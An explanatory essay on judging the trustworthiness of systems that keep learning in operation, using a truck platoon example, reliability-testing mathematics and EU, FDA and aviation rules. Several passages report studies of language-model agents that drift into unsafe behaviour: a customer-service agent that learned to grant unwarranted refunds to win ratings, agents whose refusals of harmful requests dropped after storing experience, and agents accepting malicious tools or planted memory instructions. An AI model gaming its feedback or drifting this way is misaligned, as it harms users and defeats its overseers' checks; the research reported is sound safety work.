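# Evaluating trust at runtime in systems that keep learning

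## Systems that learn in operation, and what trusting them means

A learning-enabled system has at least one component whose behaviour comes from learning and not only from rules that people wrote. The component might find pedestrians in a camera image or decide how hard to brake. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) count autonomous vehicles, uncrewed aircraft and robots among such systems. "Cyber-physical" means that the software senses and moves physical things, so a wrong output can make the system move incorrectly.

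The term leaves open when the learning happens. Engineers can train a component, test it and ship it with its learned parameters fixed, or they can ship one that keeps learning. De Niz (2020), in *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, calls the first kind "trained" and the second "evolving" machine learning, and notes that nobody knows at design time how an evolving component will behave. The EU's AI Act covers both kinds. It describes an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interprets "may" as making that capacity optional. The hard case is a component that has changed since engineers tested it and is now driving or flying a vehicle.

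Emilia Cioroaica and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering research, have treated this since 2019 as a problem of trust at runtime, that is, while the system is in real use. *Predictive Runtime Simulation for Building Trust in Cooperative Autonomous Systems* (Cioroaica, Schneider et al., 2019) sets out what trust between such systems consists of, and Cioroaica's doctoral thesis (2025) continues the work for systems that interact for the first time. This research often uses the example of a platoon, in which a lead vehicle sends its manoeuvres by radio to one or more vehicles that follow it automatically at a short distance, which saves fuel.

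Suppose a truck follows another in a platoon, and its gap-keeping software learns from experience to keep a shorter gap. That software is the evaluated component, the one whose trustworthiness somebody has to judge while the truck is on the road.

### How behaviour changes in use

The most familiar way for a deployed system to keep learning is periodic retraining. The developer collects data from use, trains a new version and releases it. The parameters don't change between releases, so engineers can in principle test each version before anyone relies on it. How much they can test depends on the time between releases. Cursor, in *Real-time RL for Composer*, describes retraining a deployed coding model on its interactions with real users and producing a new checkpoint, a saved version of the model, every five hours. Vehicles change more slowly, but Cioroaica, Blanco and Rossi, in *Timing Model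 for Predictive Simulation of Safety-critical Systems*, observe that some safety-critical products now reach customers just above the minimum quality for acceptance and receive upgrades in operation.

A component that keeps adjusting its parameters as data arrive has no releases at all. Researchers call this test-time adaptation when a deployed model does it with the data it receives in use. The truck might revise its estimate of its own braking power after every stop. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of what many small updates can do. In one experiment, language models trained themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks they had generated, and were tested every ten steps on a standard set of harmful requests. The share of safe responses drifted downwards over the run, although nothing in the training aimed at making the models less safe. These were laboratory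 models, not vehicle controllers, and the trend comes from a smoothed curve.

A system's behaviour can also change while its parameters stay fixed, because it accumulates memory. Shao and colleagues also tested this, using a coding agent (a language model that carries out programming tasks with some independence). The agent worked through a set of software repairs three times and wrote strategies based on its experience. When it was given these strategies, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of those requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The result comes from one agent on one model, but the drop in refusals is too large to attribute to noise.

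It is hard to establish whether memory itself causes violations, because a system's surroundings change while its memory grows. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email assistant through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, in the period before its collapse. Violations accumulated both for the assistant with memory and for an identical one without it, because the mail was becoming more sensitive. The researchers then saved the memory at several points, put the same questions to each saved copy without letting them enter the memory, and compared every answer with one given without memory. They attributed a violation to memory only when the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content could be traced to something stored. Violations counted this way still rose as memory grew, with no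 attacker involved. Shuffling the order of past interactions made little difference, which suggests that the stored content is the main cause. The largest effects come from questions that had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so they do not measure how often such failures occur in practice. Randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

Finally, the system can receive new components from third parties. *Towards Runtime Monitoring for malicious behaviors detection in Smart Ecosystems*, by Cioroaica, Di Giandomenico and colleagues, describes vehicles that download a "smart agent", a piece of control software, to join a platoon. The supplier may have undeclared competing interests. The software may also be running for the first time on the vehicle's hardware, where different timing can produce different results. And it may contain a logic bomb, code that stays dormant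 until an event triggers it. Language-model agents that fetch tools from the internet face a similar risk. In tests by Shao and colleagues, agents failed to recognise and reject malicious external tools in nearly 93% of cases.

Real systems can combine all of these. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, write the state of an agent at step t as

A(t) = (Θ(t), M(t), T(t), W(t)),

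where Θ stands for the model's parameters, M for memory, T for tools and skills, and W for the workflow that connects them. They then take each change apart. The agent acts and receives feedback, a mechanism proposes candidate updates, a selection rule picks one or none, and a last step commits the choice to the state. The selection rule deserves particular attention, because it usually rewards usefulness, and Chen and colleagues point out that evidence of usefulness does not license wider reuse. The truck shows why. A shorter gap that saved fuel over a thousand quiet kilometres has a good record on fuel and no record at all on emergency braking.

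*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes between changes made during a task and changes made between tasks. If the truck learns only while parked, someone can check the result before the next trip, but if it learns on the motorway, any check has to happen while it is driving.

### Why the same input may rightly give a different output

In conventional control software, a different output for the same input usually means there is a bug. A learning component's output y, however, depends on both the input x and an internal state s shaped by experience, so y = f(x, s). This means y can change when s does, even if x stays the same, and learning would have no effect if this never happened. The European Commission's guidelines accept that an adapted system may produce different results from its predecessor for the same inputs.

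When a system keeps learning, a deviation from its past behaviour is weak evidence by itself that something is wrong. Suppose the truck followed its leader at 25 m in March and follows the same leader at 14 m in June, at the same speed and on the same road. Any of three causes could produce this change. The truck may have measured its brakes more accurately and found that it had been too cautious, which is an improvement. It may have learned its stopping distance during a dry spring and be wrong about wet roads, which is a fault. Or a supplier's update may contain an instruction to shorten the gap, which is an attack. Cioroaica, Blanco and Rossi name this ambiguity as a major obstacle to detecting attacks, and Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur (2022), in *A Paradigm for Safe Adaptation of Collaborating Robots*, warn that an attacker can craft faults to exploit it.

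Comparing the truck with its own past therefore cannot show whether it can still be trusted. A more useful test is whether the follower would stop in time if the leader braked hard now. This test applies whatever caused the change. The cause still matters afterwards, because an operator would keep an improvement, retrain the truck after a fault, and inspect every other truck with the same update after an attack.

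Consequences depend on timing as well as on values. Cioroaica, Blanco and Rossi describe a car that cuts into a platoon. The follower should open a gap for it, but if the message arrives late, the follower keeps closing the gap and hits the car, even though every value in the message was correct.

### Safety, trustworthiness and trust

People often use these words as if they meant the same thing. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm. It is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, such as a truck with its brakes and load, on a particular road, behind a particular lead vehicle, so a component can't be safe on its own. Zheng and colleagues similarly write that a model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the system around it behaves correctly.

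Trustworthiness is a property of the component. A trustworthy gap-keeper will behave as the truck needs it to in the situations it will meet, whether or not anyone knows that it will.

Trust in a system is a judgement that another party makes on the available evidence. *Ecosystem Trust Profiles* (2026) defines trust as a relation in which one party, the trustor, relies on the beneficial behaviour of another, the trustee, in a situation that involves risk. In the truck, the trustor can be the program that decides whether the learned gap-keeper may command the brakes. Trust here amounts to a permission rather than a feeling, and the program grants it on evidence and can withdraw it.

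A component may be trusted more or less than it deserves. Buhnova stresses in *Trust in Ecosystems* that trustworthiness does not guarantee trust. A sound gap-keeper without a track record may never get control, in which case the platoon wastes fuel. The opposite error, giving control to an unsound gap-keeper, ends in a collision. A trust value is a number that summarises the current evidence that a component will behave safely, and it is only as reliable as that evidence. A value of 0.95 based on months of light traffic may be a very poor guide to how the component will behave in a full emergency stop.

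### Digital twin, monitor and fallback

A digital twin, one of three mechanisms that recur in proposals for judging a component at runtime, is an executable, simplified model of a component or system, fed with real-time data. In the design of Cioroaica, Di Giandomenico and colleagues, the vehicle downloads the twin together with the component. The twin can be as simple as a table of the output ranges to expect for given inputs. It runs faster than real time, so it can show what the component's next decisions would cause.

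The monitor compares what the real component does with what its twin did. It uses no information about how the component works inside, which keeps it simple enough for engineers to validate it themselves. It also treats a decision that comes too late as suspect, even if its content is right.

The fallback is a simple, previously verified behaviour that takes over when trust is withdrawn. Cioroaica and colleagues call it fail-over behaviour. In their example, it disconnects the suspect function and stops the vehicle. For the truck, the fallback is plain braking.

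### How much gap the truck needs

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real truck. Both vehicles travel at 22 m/s, about 79 km/h. The leader can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower's fallback at 6 m/s². The follower's brakes take hold 0.3 s after the leader starts to brake.

A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) to stop. The leader therefore stops after 22²/16, or about 30 m. The follower first covers 22 × 0.3 = 6.6 m at full speed and then needs another 22²/12, or about 40 m. Because the follower is never slower than the leader during the manoeuvre, the two are closest at the very end, and the gap they need at the start is the difference between their stopping distances:

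22 × 0.3 + 22²/12 − 22²/16 = 6.60 + 40.33 − 30.25 ≈ 17 m.

This leaves almost no margin, since the bumpers nearly touch when both trucks have stopped. With a gap of 14 m, the follower would still be moving at almost 6 m/s when it reached the stationary leader. A longer delay also increases the required gap, which grows to about 21 m if the delay is 0.5 s instead of 0.3 s.

The fallback needs a gap of 17 m, but the learned component may need less. If the gap-keeper can brake at the full 8 m/s², as the leader can, the braking terms cancel and 6.6 m is enough. So the truck at 14 m could be quite safe as long as the learned component stays in charge and works. But if the monitor withdraws trust just as the leader brakes hard, the fallback takes over too late to prevent a collision. The fallback can be relied on only if it takes over while the gap is still at least 17 m.

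### Four responses

Regulators and engineers can choose to approve only frozen versions of a learning component, so that the software on the road is the software they tested. They can let the component change and predict its behaviour at runtime, as the Fraunhofer group proposes, so that the fallback takes over before a bad decision takes effect. They can restrict its actions, whatever it has learned, with the "enforcers" that de Niz describes, which replace unsafe commands with safe ones. Or they can keep a running trust value and grant control according to it. *Trust Management between Systems*, from Lasaris, presents a similar model for drone swarms, which estimates how well drones coordinate and reclassifies them as trusted or malicious at each iteration.

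## Why testing before deployment does not settle the question

Engineers test a gap-keeper before release to find out how often it will fail dangerously on the road. Even for software that never changes, tests can confirm only that the failure rate meets a fairly modest requirement. If the software keeps learning, it may also change before the engineers have enough evidence about the version they tested.

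### How long a test has to last

Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and each failure is independent of the last. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), so a program that fails too often can still pass a test by luck. To keep the chance of a lucky pass at or below α, engineers have to choose T so that e^(−λT) ≤ α. The shortest test that does this lasts

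T = ln(1/α)/λ.

For 99% confidence, α is 0.01 and ln(1/α) is about 4.605. The program therefore has to run without failure for about 4.6 times as long as the average time between failures that the engineers want to claim. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) states that claiming an average of 100,000 hours between failures requires about 460,000 hours of testing.

The usual limit in civil aviation is 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) do not consider this excessive, since it still leaves about a one in ten chance that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will suffer such a failure within 30 years. The rule they quote excluded software faults, but they argue that a limit based on the risk to the aircraft must cover every cause of failure. Showing with 99% confidence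 that software meets this limit would take about 4.6 billion hours of failure-free testing, or some 525,000 years with a single copy.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar result at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, so a copy would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

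### Debugging records and redundant versions

Developers have usually removed many faults before the final test. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the falling failure rate over those repairs and extends it to the current version. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program whose failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Flight software that processes ten inputs a second must fail on no more than about 3 in 10¹⁵ of them. According to the curve, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the estimate ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

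The curve flattens because frequent faults turn up first. In IBM data that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of use. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the record of earlier repairs puts no limit on how bad that fault might be. Littlewood thinks the conservative course is to treat a repaired program as new and count only the failure-free time since the last repair.

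Redundancy works well against hardware failure, and some engineers have tried it with software. Separate teams write three versions from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one execution in a million, and the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution per second, that comes to about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour.

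Independence turned out to be a poor assumption. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's version fail is likely to make another's fail too. Measuring the dependence directly would again require impractically long tests. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of over 300.

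Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the rate and then sees t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the next t hours will also be free of failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. Higher confidence from the same evidence requires a stronger prior belief that the system is reliable. A good record with a development method doesn't justify much prior belief either. If all of n earlier projects succeeded, the estimated probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92% after ten projects.

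With cheap computing, a thousand machines that each simulate operation at 1,000 times real speed could get through 4.6 billion hours in about six months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation has eased the shortage of test hours, but they point out that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct. A simulator with the wrong friction for wet roads would repeat that error throughout its billions of hours. Littlewood and Strigini also say they never set one numerical limit for all software, though some readers had supposed they did.

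### What learning adds

These calculations assume a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli note that if the probability of failure changes over time, engineers have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which takes even more testing. Systems that keep learning have this problem because any update can change their failure rate.

A more modest target for the trucks is at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. The formula gives a requirement of 4.605/10⁻⁵ = 460,500 failure-free hours. A fleet of 1,000 trucks running the same unchanging software round the clock would accumulate them in about 19 days.

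Now suppose the shared software changes every week. A week has 168 hours, so each version collects at most 168,000 hours before the next one replaces it. The lowest failure rate that this evidence supports is

λ = 4.605/168,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

nearly three times the target. If each truck learns separately, the trucks no longer share a version, and each version has only the 168 hours of its own truck. These support a rate of 4.605/168, or about 0.03 per hour, which is one failure in every 36 hours of driving. A truck that drives only 50 hours a week supports no better than 0.09. Even these weak claims come too late to protect anyone, because the hours come from real traffic and are complete only when the version is about to disappear. On its first day, a new version has no record at all.

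After an update, some of the old test evidence may well still apply, and Bayesian methods exist for carrying it over. But although a week of learning probably changes little in the system, a small change can have a large effect on its behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software does not respond smoothly to its inputs, so good behaviour in one case does not guarantee good behaviour in a neighbouring one. They also cite evidence that in some large systems, after a long series of repairs, the next repair was as likely to do harm as good. Those repairs were at least meant to fix known faults, whereas learning that rewards fuel savings is not designed to improve safety at all.

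### Other reasons why a passed test may stop applying

A test supports claims only about similar conditions. According to Littlewood, nobody can use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. For example, 460,500 failure-free hours on dry motorways do not show how reliably a gap-keeper will work on ice. Structural engineers can allow for the unexpected by testing a part under a heavier load than it will carry in use, but software tends to fail on particular combinations of events, so there is often no equivalent of a heavier load.

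A learning system also influences the data it learns from next. A truck that follows the vehicle ahead closely gives other cars little room to cut in, so it gets little practice in making room for them. Shao and colleagues observed a harmful loop of this kind in a simulated customer-service agent, which they ran for 100 rounds and tested with ten queries every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began using refunds to get good ratings. Ten queries are a coarse measure, but a tester who stopped at round 50 would have had no warning of the collapse.

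Components that pass their tests separately can be unsafe in combination, and some may be added after testing ends. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, an automatic search rearranged the steps by which a language model wrote code and kept the arrangement that performed best. That arrangement generated three answers and selected one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though this procedure looks harmless. The selection step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was sometimes the most dangerous.

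Testing for logic bombs and other dormant faults should be measured by how many opportunities the trigger had to take effect, not by hours. Chen and colleagues make this point about attacks that plant an instruction in an agent's memory for later use. If a logic bomb in the gap-keeper waits for a particular radio message, a thousand hours without that message do not test it. Inspecting the code might reveal it, but agents rarely reject malicious tools on their own. Even when Shao and colleagues explicitly told the best of their six models to check for safety first, it refused only 69.0% of the malicious tools.

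### Agents that became less safe through their own updates

Most of the direct evidence that updates invalidate earlier test results comes from language-model agents, such as the coding agent whose refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. No model acted unsafely without memory, but when given a memory of past actions and the feedback on them, the models acted unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, because they repeated whatever had worked before. One medical agent offered a user with a gunshot wound only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the figure shows how strongly a misleading record can affect a model, but not how often such a record arises in practice.

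In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect their own experience. The agents carried out harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, stored what they had learned, and retrieved three stored items at each step of later tasks. The models' parameters never changed. The researchers then measured how often the agents complied with harmful requests. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 37% to 50% in one web test and from 21.2% to 29.0% in the household. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it rose from 17% to 23% in the same web test and from 30.1% to 39.0% in the household. The rate rose for every model on all three sets of tests, although none of the agents was safe to begin with.

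A longer prompt alone can change how a language model behaves. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by replacing the stored experience with additional instructions of the same length. In a run where GPT-4o had reached 51% on the web tasks, the replacement brought it back to 38%, almost its starting level. In the cases that had turned unsafe, the stored experience mostly described how to complete a task and rarely when to refuse one. Agents that kept storing experience during use became less safe early on, and none recovered its initial level of safety. Adding experience of refusals helped, but the agents then also refused harmless tasks.

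Updates to a model's parameters can have similar effects. Shao and colleagues tested a computer-operating agent that avoided phishing websites before it trained itself but not afterwards. Systems can also lose ordinary skills. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports such losses after changes to workflows, skills, memory and parameters, although the average loss for memory was only 2.3%, and protecting well-supported entries cut it to 0.7%. Even a small average loss would matter for a truck if it affected emergency braking, which the truck hardly ever practises.

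Attempts to restore lost safety have so far only partly worked. Additional safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Shao and colleagues also told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, but its refusal rate recovered only to 66.9%. These results, too, come from language models, not vehicle controllers.

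### What testing still does

Tests find frequent faults quickly, and a single serious failure is enough to reject a version. They can also support moderate claims about reliability. The software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has to work only when something goes wrong. To be 99% confident that it fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, engineers need about 46,000 demands without a failure, and Littlewood reports that they ran such a test after the system was licensed. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes the standard's caveat that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate with such testing.

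Testing is worth most for the parts that do not learn. Sizewell's complex software has a much simpler hard-wired backup, and Littlewood shows how to use the difference. If the chance that the backup contains a fault is independent of whether the main system fails, then

P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(backup is not perfect).

If the first factor is 10⁻⁴ and the second is 10⁻², their product is 10⁻⁶, which would be very hard to show by testing the whole system. In the truck, the gap-keeper is the main system and plain braking, if it starts in time, is the backup. After an update, the first factor is unknown again, but the second still holds because the backup has not changed.

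### Whether runtime evidence is just as scarce

A runtime monitor has to determine only whether the truck could still stop in time if the gap-keeper's next command were a bad one. This depends on the truck's current speed, distance and brakes, not on the gap-keeper's learning history. At 22 m/s and with a gap of 25 m, for example, the fallback needs 17 m, which leaves 8 m to spare. A few seconds of data would be far too little to estimate how often the gap-keeper will fail over its lifetime, since even 168 hours are too few to judge a version, but the monitor does not need that estimate.

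The shortage remains, however. A truck that makes one decision per second makes 3,600 an hour. To stay within 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, it can make only about three undetected dangerous decisions in a billion, and no record of uneventful seconds could establish that. The evidence has to concern the runtime check, which can stay the same while the component learns. Suppose the gap-keeper issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours. The check then has to catch 99 out of 100 such commands. Applying the test formula to commands instead of hours shows that it must catch about 460 in a row, and engineers can stage that many on a test track. The result holds only as long as the staged commands resemble those the gap-keeper issues after it has learned, and the gap-keeper doesn't start issuing dangerous commands much more often than once in 1,000 hours.

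## The case for approving only fixed versions

The simplest response to the shortage of evidence is to let the software change only when engineers approve a new version. The gap-keeper learns offline, on the developer's computers, from data the trucks collected. Engineers freeze the result, test it and release it to the fleet. The trucks keep recording data, but nothing they record affects how they drive until the next version passes its tests.

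The freeze has to cover everything that can alter behaviour, including memory, tools and workflow as well as parameters. The coding agent that began to accept harmful requests after storing its own strategies did so without any change to its parameters. Zheng and colleagues also recommend versioning the written assumptions about a component, such as the sensor quality it needs, and updating them together with the model and its training data.

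### What a fixed version makes possible

Test results need a stable object to refer to. A fleet can pool its failure-free hours only while every truck runs the same software.

Freezing also makes deviations a useful warning sign again. If a learning truck shortens its gap, it may have improved. A frozen truck cannot have learned on the road, so the same change suggests a fault or tampering. An operator can check for tampering by comparing the installed software with the approved copy. An attacker can still contaminate the data for the next version, but that version has to pass its tests before it controls a truck.

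Fixed versions make failures easier to reproduce. After a near miss, investigators can load the same version, replay the recorded inputs with their original timing and look for the decision that went wrong. A truck that learns while driving could allow the same replay by saving its state every second. But each truck's state would be different, so a repair that works for one might not work for another.

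Responsibility is clearer too, because the company that released the version approved the exact software that was driving. If the truck had learned on the road, the manufacturer and the operator could argue over whether the learning method or the operator's routes were to blame.

### What the EU AI Act permits

The AI Act does not require frozen software, even for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include some safety components of regulated products. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must mitigate any such feedback loop. A truck that follows closely, and so gets little practice in making room for other cars, may be in such a loop if "biased" covers a skewed sample of traffic. The same paragraph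 allows backup or fail-safe plans as a way to make a system robust, which would include the truck's plain braking.

Under Article 43(4), according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification", even if it stays with its current user. For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the initial assessment must have covered these changes. It lists a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that can turn a product into a new system.

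A system that learns a truck's following distance on the motorway could therefore keep its approval under these rules. The difficulty is determining the change in advance. The provider cannot know what value the system will learn, but it can specify which quantity may change and by how much. This is easy for a following distance but very hard for a neural network in which millions of parameters change at once. Article 43(4) does not limit the size of a planned change or prescribe a test for it.

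Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. The National Law Review reports that the law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The postponement does not mention the part of the Act that contains Article 43, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply.

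Most of the Act does not apply directly to the products in Section B of Annex I, which include motor vehicles. The EU will add corresponding requirements to sectoral laws later. The truck's manufacturer can therefore learn from Article 43(4) as a model, but cannot use its procedure today.

### Planned changes in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives planned changes more structure. Under its current guidance for medical devices with AI software, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer submits a plan with its application to market the device. FDA slides on the previous version, from December 2024, list three parts: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. These set out what the manufacturer will change and how it will assess each change. Once the FDA has authorised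 the plan, it counts as a technological characteristic of the device.

Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each one, though other modifications can still require one. The plans are optional. They may also cover modifications that software implements automatically. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery describes the 2023 draft as covering these, but the FDA may not now accept everything it was considering then.

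### Aviation and road vehicles

Aviation authorities have issued guidance, but the industry's standard is unfinished. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, cite 2024 and 2026 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They read it, along with US guidance and research on spacecraft, as placing a learned component behind an independently designed monitor, within hard limits and under human supervision. Their employer's own product follows this pattern, so they have an interest in reading the guidance this way. The pattern would work for either a frozen component or one that keeps learning, so it does not settle whether software may learn in flight.

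SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, formed a joint committee in 2019 to develop a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. Slides from about the same time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026, while the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave 31 December 2026. Grosvenor and colleagues still describe the standard as in development in a paper that mentions events of September 2026. The European Union has required the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components.

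For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and artificial intelligence, and UL 4600 covers the evaluation of autonomous products. A truck manufacturer can use both standards to organise its safety argument, but neither serves as a permit.

### A planned change for the truck

Suppose the approved gap-keeper follows at 25 m when both trucks travel at 22 m/s. The manufacturer expects fleet data to justify a shorter gap, and it submits a plan with the first version. As before, the numbers are illustrative.

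- Only the target gap on dry motorways may change. The fallback, the monitor and the response to cars cutting in stay as they are, and on wet roads the truck keeps its original settings.
- The gap may never be shorter than 22 m at this speed, and each release may shorten it by at most 1 m. That leaves the fallback enough room even if its brakes take hold only after 0.5 s. A simple check outside the learned component enforces the limit.
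- Before each release, engineers stage 460 emergencies on a test track. The leader brakes hard, the gap-keeper issues a bad command, and the fallback has to stop the truck without contact. All 460 have to succeed, as in the earlier calculation for the runtime check. Ten trucks then use the new version for a month before the others receive it.
- Every truck keeps a copy of the previous version, including its memory. If the fallback intervenes twice as often as before, the whole fleet returns to that copy. The trucks widen the gap to 25 m at once but replace the software only when parked, because a swap at speed would be a manoeuvre that nobody had tested.

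In an FDA-style plan, the first two points would belong to the description of modifications and the third to the modification protocol. The fallback needs 17 m, so the impact assessment would have to justify reducing the margin beyond that from 8 m to 5 m. A gap of 14 m is outside the plan and would need a new approval.

This example is unusually favourable because a shorter gap always makes an emergency stop harder, whereas most learned behaviour has no single worst case to test in advance. Engineers could test the fallback at 22 m once, at the first approval, and the result would also cover every longer gap at that speed. The truck could then adjust its gap between 22 m and 25 m while driving without weakening that evidence. A strict defender of freezing would still object that a different gap changes how other drivers behave, which the staged stops do not test.

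### What freezing costs

A fleet with frozen software keeps its known faults until the next release. Suppose engineers discover a fault that causes one dangerous failure in 50,000 hours. A thousand trucks that each drive 50 hours a week reach that total weekly, so the fleet will have an average of one dangerous failure for each week of testing and approval. In the meantime, the operator can return to an older version or order a wider gap, but this helps only if the older version lacks the fault or the wider gap makes it harmless.

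Much of the delay comes from updating the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that this work is largely manual, costly and error-prone. Engineers also tend to overestimate how much of the argument a change affects, which can lead to unnecessary rework. Abeywickrama and colleagues built a tool that regenerates parts of the argument when a formal model or its results change, and demonstrated it on a scenario with a nuclear inspection robot. Updates from one of their two verification methods still needed manual links.

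Rules can make the delay worse. Under the Omnibus, if a type of high-risk system was on the market before the new requirements apply, systems of that type remain exempt until their design changes significantly, unless they are intended for public authorities. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave an old version unchanged, even if a redesigned one would be safer.

A single version also has to suit every truck. If the whole fleet uses one fixed gap, the trucks with the best brakes have to keep the distance that the worst ones need, even though a fallback that brakes at 7 m/s² instead of 6 needs a gap of only 11 m.

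Finally, a fixed version can become unsafe when conditions change. If wear reduces the fallback's braking from 6 to 5 m/s², the truck needs almost 25 m to stop safely. At a gap of 22 m, it would hit the stationary leader at about 5 m/s, even though its software has not changed since the engineers approved it. Perception can also go out of date. Grosvenor and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained on summer images that behaves differently once the leaves change colour. They also cite operating experience from nuclear plants, where the main worry about common failures is a software fault that every identical copy contains. Identical trucks can pool their evidence, but they may also share a fault that affects all of them on the first icy morning.

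### Whether frequent releases keep the benefits

Defenders of freezing reply that a truck can respond to its surroundings without changing its software. It can measure its braking power and enter the result into a fixed formula, so that its following distance grows as the brakes wear. Revising this estimate after every stop is a small form of learning, and a very strict freeze would exclude it. But engineers can test the formula in advance for every value the estimate may take. The method works only for conditions that the designers foresaw and that the truck can measure.

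For rare events, offline learning may even be faster. If a situation arises once in 10,000 hours of driving, a truck that drives 50 hours a week meets it about once in four years, whereas a fleet of 1,000 such trucks meets it about five times a week. A monthly release could draw on about 20 cases, when a truck learning alone would probably not have seen one.

The experimental evidence is indirect. Cursor retrains its model every five hours, which shows that rapid releases are technically possible, but it is a coding model, and its errors do not cause collisions. The agents that became less safe as they stored experience support the case for a freeze. However, some models also became less safe when they retrained themselves on coding tasks. Offline retraining could cause similar damage, and the policy would then depend on tests to detect it.

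Grosvenor and colleagues found that a frozen model combined with validated physics scored highest of five methods at predicting the risk of collisions in orbit, ahead of language models fully fine-tuned for the task. They conclude that the trustworthy design loses no accuracy. But they compared different kinds of model, not one model with and without learning in use, so the result does not show what a model loses by being frozen. Comparisons of adapted and frozen forecasters address that more directly, though a forecaster does not control a vehicle. To settle the question for the truck, someone would have to run the same gap-keeper with continuous learning and with frequent releases, and compare the dangerous failures.

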